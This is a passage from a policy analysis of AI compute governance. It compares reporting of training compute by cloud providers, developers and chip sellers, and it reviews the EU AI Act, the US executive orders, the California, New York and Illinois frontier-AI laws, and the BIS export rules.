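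The paper rates record keeping as "highly feasible", but the records limit what can be verified. A provider could challenge a claim that a customer had used very little compute, but would struggle to disprove a claim about which model the compute was used for.

Customers might object that they chose a cloud provider partly because it promised not to watch them. Both papers answer that the basic checks need only billing records, which providers already have. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that the rules would apply to few companies, and that privacy laws generally protect people's data more strictly than companies' data. These answers deal fairly well with what the provider would learn, but the government would also get information it doesn't have now. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with reports from every leading company would be an unusually attractive target for spies,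 and that its staff could take valuable knowledge to a competitor. The same danger applies to reports from developers, which would probably contain more secrets.

Customers could also move abroad. In 2023, Egan and Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, most of them owned by US technology companies. A US rule would therefore have covered much of the world's data centre capacity at first. But they expected customers who valued privacy to gradually move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments adopted similar ones. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, although Egan and Heim favoured trying diplomacy first. Reporting by cloud providers would then depend on control of the chip supply, even if chip makers never reported anything about training.

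Reporting by cloud providers can also miss a developer that spreads its work across several providers in the same country. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers near the threshold, and that the government collect regional totals of smaller usage every six months. An unexplained rise in medium-sized jobs from one region could be an early sign that developers are splitting their work to avoid attention.

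### Developers

Only the developer can report a figure for a model directly. The literature on thresholds mostly assumes this and focuses on why compute is convenient to ask about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that compute can be estimated early, that training cannot happen without it, and that others can verify the figure afterwards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Some companies have also supported thresholds. Microsoft suggested in 2023 that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate.

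Reporting would also take a developer little work once it had decided what to count. The developer already has the logs, and one calculation takes far less work than the safety tests that may follow. A government could ask for an estimate before training, which would give it months to prepare, and a corrected figure afterwards.

The number of reports will probably grow, however. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, and warned that this could strain regulators. These figures count models rather than companies, so there would be fewer reporters than reports. A regulator could probably read 165 short reports easily. Studying the safety of 165 models would be much harder, but the duties attached to the threshold would create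 that work regardless of who reported the compute.

A developer's report is less useful if nobody can tell whether it is false. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that current oversight depends too much on what AI companies choose to disclose, and that these companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. A developer could omit a training run or choose a counting method that gives a lower total. Shavit describes how a developer could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. To prevent this, he would require developers to start every run from random parameters generated by a known method, so that inspectors could check the starting point.

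A supporter of developer reporting could reply that tax authorities also rely on people's own accounts of their income. These accounts are fairly reliable when employers and banks also report the income, and much less so when nobody else does. Shavit makes a related assumption that developers may want to break the rules but will do so only if they can still appear to be complying. If he is right, the provider's records only need to make a large lie risky, which doesn't require measuring training compute precisely. A 30% understatement could easily escape notice, but a developer would struggle to justify reporting 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 70 million chip-hours.

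This reply is stronger for companies that submit a false report than for those that submit none. A regulator can't tell that a report is missing unless it already knows the developer exists. The first useful record of an unknown developer would come from a cloud provider or chip seller.

### Whether training compute is the right thing to report

All three proposals assume that training compute is worth knowing. Hooker (2024) disputes this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her two main reasons are that better algorithms achieve the same result with less training compute, and that a model can become more capable after training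 if it uses more compute to answer each question.

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a developer could after three years match a model trained on 10^26 FLOP with one-sixteenth as much compute, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would miss the new model, and so would one of 10^25. Distillation and fine-tuning can have a similar effect with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

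The second problem concerns inference, which means running a model after training it. A developer can let a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it try many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that does more work for each answer. These figures illustrate how large the gap could be and are not measurements. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold and the former US one both leave out inference.

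*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could undermine the whole approach of training thresholds, but also that the gains from it level off unless researchers find better ways to use it. Running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of that compute, so more inference doesn't automatically turn a small model into a frontier model.

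Measuring inference instead would be difficult. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes a million tokens of reasoning to solve one problem, at two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about six minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation, though it would take longer in practice because models usually generate text less efficiently. No provider could pick those few minutes out from ordinary usage by looking at chip-hours. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also points out that a threshold including inference would depend on how someone used a model, so the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another.

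Supporters of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, to be followed by tests of what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. Despite his criticism, Ansari also considers training thresholds a useful filter and thinks governments should add rules for inference.

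I find this reply only half convincing, because a careful test after a filter can correct cases the filter wrongly flagged but not cases it missed.

Later tests can clear a harmless model that passes the threshold, but nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below it. Lowering the threshold would reduce this risk but bring in more models. In the forecast for 2028, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP roughly doubles the number. Heim and Koessler suggest more research on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Only developers know which algorithms they used, so this measure would make a regulator more dependent on them and leave cloud providers with less to check.

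Rules for inference would put more of the work on whoever runs the model, often a cloud provider or a company that sells access to it. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial operation. But he judges none of them adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules. Know-your-customer checks would be harder than for training, because a provider would face huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few large contracts. Monitoring individual requests would also reveal much more about the people making them.

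Requiring a report at the training stage has a practical advantage, because regulators can still deal with one known developer. Training a frontier model takes weeks on a large cluster. Sastry and colleagues point out that one copy of a finished model needs relatively little compute, and that copies can spread to people whom no regulator can identify. However, a report at the training stage misses much of what makes a model dangerous.

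### Fuel taxes, carbon taxes and bank reports

Governments have faced a similar choice about where to collect taxes. In simple economic models, it makes no difference whether the seller or the buyer sends a tax to the government, because the price adjusts. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion, Muehlegger and Slemrod, 2016) tested this with US diesel taxes. Some states collected the tax from filling stations, some from distributors and some from prime suppliers, the large firms at the top of the supply chain. The study compared how much of the tax reached the pump price under each arrangement.

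Collecting the fuel tax further up the supply chain substantially increased the share passed on in the pump price, and states also raised more revenue. The researchers think evasion probably explains this. A filling station that evades the tax can undercut competitors that pay it, so the average price rises by less than the tax. When a large supplier has already paid the tax, the station can't evade it.

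This is good evidence that the choice of reporter can change how much people evade a rule, but it supports reporting by chip makers less directly. Filling stations are numerous and often small, whereas only tens of organisations develop frontier models, so moving the duty upstream would reduce the number of reporters far less. The supplier also took over paying the tax, but a chip maker could not take over reporting training compute because it doesn't know the figure.

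Carbon taxes make an even stronger case for placing the duty upstream. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), Metcalf and Weisbach calculated that the United States could cover about 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a tax from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90% at a modest extra cost. Most would be firms that produce or process fossil fuels. The government would not have to measure the exhaust from every car and boiler, because the carbon in a fuel largely determines how much carbon dioxide burning it releases.

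Chip sales give only an upper limit on how much computing the chips will do. Over four years at 40% utilisation, an H100 would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations. An owner of 2,000 H100s could in principle spend all four years training one model with 10^26 operations, or could use them only to answer customers' questions. A chip can also work for many customers in turn, unlike a tonne of coal, which burns once, in one place. Counting chips upstream could therefore replace counting them downstream, but it could not replace counting operations.

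Diesel is a closer parallel, because its tax depends on what people use it for. Fuel for road vehicles is taxable in the United States, while fuel for heating and farm machinery is largely exempt. Suppliers can't see where each gallon ends up, so they put red dye in the untaxed fuel, and an inspector who finds red fuel in a lorry's tank knows that someone has broken the rules. Shavit's snapshots would similarly leave a trace of how chips were used that an inspector could find later, though dye is far cheaper and simpler.

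Bank reporting is the model for reporting by compute providers. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any suspicious activity. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the cash rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their cash into deposits below $10,000, a practice known as structuring that later became a crime in itself. A duty on intermediaries can evidently work, but only once the penalties are credible, and customers can evade a public threshold by staying below it.

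The second rule has produced more reports than investigators seem able to use. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, covered 19 of them that had filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and a report can help an investigation without anyone calling the bank, so the true share of useful reports may be higher. But banks face penalties for failing to report and few for reporting too much, so they have a reason to file when in doubt.

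Egan and Heim expect a scheme for compute to cost much less than complying with financial crime rules, because it would affect only a small number of customers at a few well-resourced providers. They cite an estimate that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on such compliance in 2022.

That seems right for a duty to report customers who pass a fixed amount of compute. A provider can apply such a rule with its billing records, and even a regulator with a small staff could read the results. But Egan and Heim's "high-risk" profiles are closer to the rule on suspicious activity. Some of their criteria, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, require judgement, and a provider that feared a penalty would probably interpret them broadly.

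## Laws that make developers report

Governments that set compute thresholds have mostly placed the duty to report on developers. The US executive order of 2023, the EU's AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois all do this. Of these, only the AI Act clearly requires the developer to record its compute figure for a regulator. In the three states, a developer calculates its own compute total, decides whether the law applies to it and, if so, files safety documents.

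| Law | Who has duties | Does the developer file its compute figure? | What it files, and with whom | What the public sees | Who can check the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Only if officials asked for it | Training plans, security measures and test results, with the Commerce Department | Nothing | The Commerce Department, through questions |
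| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | A notice within two weeks and documentation on request, with the European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Incident reports within 15 days and quarterly risk summaries, with the Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Nobody has this specific task |
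| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No, unless the state adds it to the form | Registration, incident reports within 72 hours and quarterly risk summaries, with a new state office | As in California, plus a list of registered companies | The new office, if it asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Apparently not | Disclosure statements and incident reports within 72 hours, with state authorities | As in California, plus material from audits | Auditors from 2028, but only indirectly |

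### The US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The legal authority for this reporting was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industries important to national defence. Separate provisions of the order covered large computing clusters and foreign customers of cloud companies.

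Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from theft, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model performed in tests where people deliberately try to make it misbehave. They didn't have to report the total number of operations, so officials would have known that a company was above 10^26 operations but not by how much, unless they asked.

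The government probably received at least some reports. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, and the department ran a pilot survey that year. It didn't publish the companies' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether any included a compute figure or whether officials questioned one.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to begin within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

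The proposed rule applied the threshold to a training run, whereas the order had applied it to a model. Read literally, the rule would have let a developer train a model in three stages of 5 × 10^25 operations each, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26, without reporting any of them. Shavit had warned about this kind of evasion a year earlier. The Commerce Department might have prevented it by treating the stages as one run, but it never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

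### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Since developers plan large runs and book the chips well in advance, they will usually know before training starts that a model will pass the threshold. A developer that didn't know would still have to report early in a very large run. For example, a run that spread 10^26 FLOP evenly over 90 days would pass 10^25 on day 9, and the notice would be due by day 23.

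The notice must show that the model meets the condition, so in practice it has to include some account of the compute. The developer can also argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

Developers of general-purpose models must also include the compute figure in their technical documentation. An annex to the Act lists the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, along with training time and energy consumption. Developers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they carry systemic risk.

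The documentation duty lets the Commission question developers that claim to be below the EU threshold. If a company says it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, officials can ask for the documentation behind that number. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model, so the duty starts at about one-thousandth of the threshold in the three US states. In those states, a developer that believes it used 8 × 10^25 FLOP does not have to file anything.

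The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from developers, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

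Testing a model would be a poor way to check how much compute went into it, because a small model with good training data can match a larger one. Training logs and cloud invoices would be better evidence. The Commission could demand the developer's copies of both, but the article that gives it this power doesn't mention compute providers. It might therefore end up checking the developer's number against the developer's own records.

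Another annex contains a hint of a broader approach. It lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether a model below 10^25 FLOP also carries systemic risk. The Commission can judge training compute from a combination of the training's estimated cost, duration and energy consumption. A compute provider would know a lot about all three, but the Act doesn't require it to share that information.

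No notification, information request or fine involving a specific compute figure seems to have become public by late November 2026. Some may exist, since the Commission has to protect trade secrets and had been able to enforce the rules for less than four months. The Commission would also find it hard to win a dispute close to the threshold while it accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

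### One threshold in three states

California was the first state to pass such a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

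All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds. Revenue is much easier to check than training compute, because companies of that size normally have audited accounts.

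New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), relies heavily on the developer's own calculation of its training compute. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model therefore seems to be exempt, and so would not have to find out how much compute the original developer used.

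The definition in New York's law doesn't mention synthetic data. The European Commission counts synthetic data unless it is publicly accessible, and including it can be enough to push a model over a threshold. New York leaves developers to interpret the definition, and a developer that decides synthetic data doesn't count has no duty to explain this to the state.

Developers in New York and California must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. In New York, the report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The required items don't include the compute figure, and neither do California's confidential reports. Those consist of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of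 their models, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, revenue and connections to New York, because they may need evidence of how they classified themselves. This is sensible advice, since an investigator would want to see that memorandum first. But the Act itself doesn't require anybody to write one or send it to the state.

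### Registration in New York

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew their disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or other important details change.

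The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company's presence on the list implies that it has trained, or at least started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This gives the public only a little information, but neither SB 53 nor Biden's order provided for any similar disclosure.

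DIGIT may be able to get training compute figures without a new law. Under the Act, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT can also consider extra reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could presumably ask for each model's training compute and how the developer counted it. Registered companies could answer easily, but DIGIT would still have to find the companies that should have registered and didn't.

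A company that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. DIGIT can also charge the company the fees it avoided. If a large developer doesn't publish or submit a required document, the state's Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Infobae, a spokesperson declined to give details about how the state would act against companies that don't register. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, which should soon provide some staff for this work.

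Lying about compute might not break the Act's main rule against false statements. That rule covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and whether the developer follows its own safety framework. False information in the disclosure statement carries a separate penalty, but the disclosure statement doesn't yet include a question about compute. This seems like another good reason for DIGIT to add one.

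An earlier version of the Act would have been easier to check in some respects. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An investigator could have compared that amount with cloud bills. The earlier version also covered companies that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, so a developer couldn't have escaped the Act just because the smaller model took little compute to train. Lawmakers removed these tests and a requirement for annual independent audits when they brought the Act closer to California's law.

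### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois kept the audit requirement. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publication of the report. The developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

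Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to outside verification. An auditor does check whether the developer complies with the law's safety framework requirements, but the description is much less accurate for compute, because the audit happens only once a developer has accepted that it is above 10^26 operations. A company that wrongly puts itself below the threshold will not be audited.

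Audits could still catch a narrower kind of undercounting. Suppose a developer applies its framework to one model but not to another that it says used 9 × 10^25 operations. A careful auditor might ask why the second model was left out and ask to see the calculation. But judging by summaries of the law, the auditor doesn't have to recalculate training compute, and the developer could object that the question is outside the audit's scope.

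California lawmakers also considered requiring independent audits starting in 2030, but they dropped the requirement from SB 53 as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis.

A developer's own staff could also expose a false figure. California protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, and Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates to the employee who made the report. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they might not cover an engineer who schedules training runs, who would know much more about the compute.

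### Putting the state laws into practice

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment whose lead writer is Scott Singer, has the fullest discussion of how to implement these laws. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. It treats which companies the law should cover as one of the important early decisions. SB 53 provides little verification of which companies are covered. California can ask whether a published framework is any good, but the developer decides whether it has to publish one.

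The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, compared the three states in October. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a fair defence of letting companies write their own safety frameworks, but it applies less well to the threshold, which is a fixed number in all three laws and one of their most prescriptive parts.

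According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which includes the 10^26 threshold. The recommendations aren't binding, and the department will have to make them without filed compute figures, because SB 53 doesn't collect any. The Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts' estimates when it wrote in 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26, and the state may have to do the same. If the projections quoted by Mondaq are right, there will be about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the department will have to estimate compute for many more borderline cases.

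### Federal law and other countries

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but has not yet replaced these three. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June 2026 the order had not displaced the states' rules, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on AI development for three years but leave many of the others in place.

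They introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, though an opinion newsletter is not the best source for a bill's contents. Spending would be easier to check against a company's accounts than FLOP would. At the rate Tom's Hardware estimates for the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use would pass $10 billion in about ten months. But spending is even less informative than compute about any single model. Congress had not passed this or any of the other federal proposals by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

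Current federal policy is voluntary and doesn't use a compute threshold. According to Mondaq's article on Illinois, a recent executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Developers therefore don't classify themselves, which is an advantage, but the director would still need a way to learn about their models. In September, Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it.

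South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the systems that need extra safety measures. Their operators submit the results of those measures to the science ministry. As in the US state laws, the threshold mainly determines who is covered.

### Whether anyone has tested a developer's figure

No authority in any of these places seems to have publicly challenged a developer's compute figure, but this doesn't show that the figures are accurate. The Commerce Department lost its mandate before its rule was final, and the laws in New York and Illinois don't apply yet. California's has applied for almost a year, but its officials don't receive a figure they could challenge.

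A false compute figure may not help the best-known companies much. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly among the developers these laws are meant for, and OpenAI publicly endorsed SB 315. A false figure would be more useful to a company that is less well known or close to the threshold. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue also risks less by misreporting, since the civil penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act's penalty section apply only to large developers.

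New York could provide the first public test when DIGIT publishes its list of registered companies. Anyone will be able to compare the list with outside estimates of which models used more than 10^26 operations. If a large company with such a model is missing, DIGIT can ask it why. The company might reply that it used only 9 × 10^25 operations, and DIGIT would then need records from somebody else, such as the company's cloud provider, to check.

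## Rules aimed at cloud providers, data centres and chip sellers

Since 2023 the US government has been trying to get records from cloud providers, data centres and chip sellers, though mostly to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands rather than to check what developers report. Several attempts never took effect. The rules now in force cover chips, customers and electricity, and none appears to require anyone to report a model's training compute.

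| Rule or bill | Who would report | What they would report or record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster duty | Owners of very large clusters | Location and computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US customer-identification proposal (2024) | US cloud providers | Foreign customers and their large training runs | Apparently never made final |
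| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Chip exporters and approved data-centre operators | Where chips went and how operators protected them | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Who owns a data centre's customers, plus monthly lists of some chip sales | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| EU data-centre reporting scheme | Data-centre operators | Energy, water and waste heat | In force |
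| AI Environmental Impacts Act (US) | Operators of AI sites above 50 megawatts | Environmental effects | In House committees |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Chip makers | Chip locations and signs of diversion | In the Senate's version of the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act (US) | Up to the Commerce Department | Up to the Commerce Department | Passed the House, not the Senate |

### Large clusters and foreign customers

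Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, covered hardware as well as models. Any organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power to the Commerce Department. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and reached a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The networking condition helped to separate AI clusters from ordinary web servers, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly.

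A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it could carry out 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But a developer willing to wait 90 days could do the same with the 32,500 H100s in the earlier example, whose combined peak speed is a third of the cluster threshold. A company could also have put 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres without reporting either. Under the cluster duty, the government would have learned where the largest sites were, but not about every cluster capable of a reportable training run.

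The order's other provision told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. According to Heim and Egan, this initially meant every model above 10^26 operations. Foreign companies that resold US cloud services would also have to identify their customers. Biden's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, based these duties on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, which explains why they applied only to foreigners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, but they are American, so their providers would have had nothing to report about them.

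*Governing Through the Cloud* recommended extending these records to domestic customers at the frontier. This would have given the Commerce Department a second source of information alongside the developer reports it was already collecting, but the department never proposed it.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed rules for identifying foreign customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity, look into who owned it, and record its name, address, contact details, means of payment and the IP addresses it connected from. A provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked, so in practice it would have needed some information from every customer.

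Providers would also have had to report the dates, chip type and estimated number of operations for large training runs by foreign customers. This is the closest any of these rules has come to making a provider report training compute. But the provider could have named the model only by asking the customer.

Public comments supported the aim more than the method. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government should stop foreign hackers from exploiting US clouds, but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing hardware over the internet.) In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen called customer identification an important step but urged BIS to delay the rules on monitoring AI models until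 it had persuaded allies to adopt matching ones.

Their objection seems right for the AI part of the proposal. Few foreign customers would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and any that could afford it could also afford to move to a provider in another country. A hacker who rents a few servers for a week is less likely to move, so identity checks by one country alone would still be of some use against hackers.

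BIS doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a third-party index entry for the proposal, listed no final version. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The government could probably still revive the identity checks, because they come from an earlier order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021.

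### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control where advanced AI chips went worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export them to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies, small orders and approved data centres. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and approved data centres had until January 15, 2026 to meet basic security standards.

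The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which for most purposes is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. A regulator using TPP therefore doesn't need to know which number format the customer will choose, which is an improvement on the executive order's definition of a cluster.

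A customer could receive chips with a combined 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take almost six months to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Larger buyers could apply for approval as data-centre operators. With the broadest approval, a company could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. To show that it was complying, the company would have needed an up-to-date count of its chips by country, which is a large part of what a chip registry would contain.

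One provision did depend on training compute, requiring a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An exporter would have needed to know a model's training compute, but the developer would still have calculated it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It didn't replace the rule straight away, but BIS issued guidance that drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Ten megawatts could power the servers for roughly 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling. For the next 18 months, companies in China couldn't buy the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

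### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed most of that gap on November 19, 2026, when its rule on remote access took effect and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or about 20 other places, or to their subsidiaries. That is 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks with 72 chips each.

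The chip seller must make the first check, by obtaining evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew the chips would serve such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later begins serving these customers above the threshold must get authorisation for chips it already has. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

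Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading chips across several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity at "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool. The 2023 executive order counted only machines in one data centre, so the change helps detect training runs split across sites. It helps less when a run is divided between unrelated providers.

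The threshold is still a poor guide to how much computing a customer does, because it measures available capacity and does not appear to depend on how long that capacity is rented. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold, although at 40% utilisation it could carry out only about 3.4 × 10^22 operations. If the company rented 700 H100s for a year, it would be below the threshold but could carry out 8.7 × 10^24 operations, about 250 times as many.

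The rule also creates something like a small chip registry. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet a monthly reporting requirement. The reports must list the buyer and other parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These are good upstream records, but they cover only some sales to five countries and no data centres in the United States.

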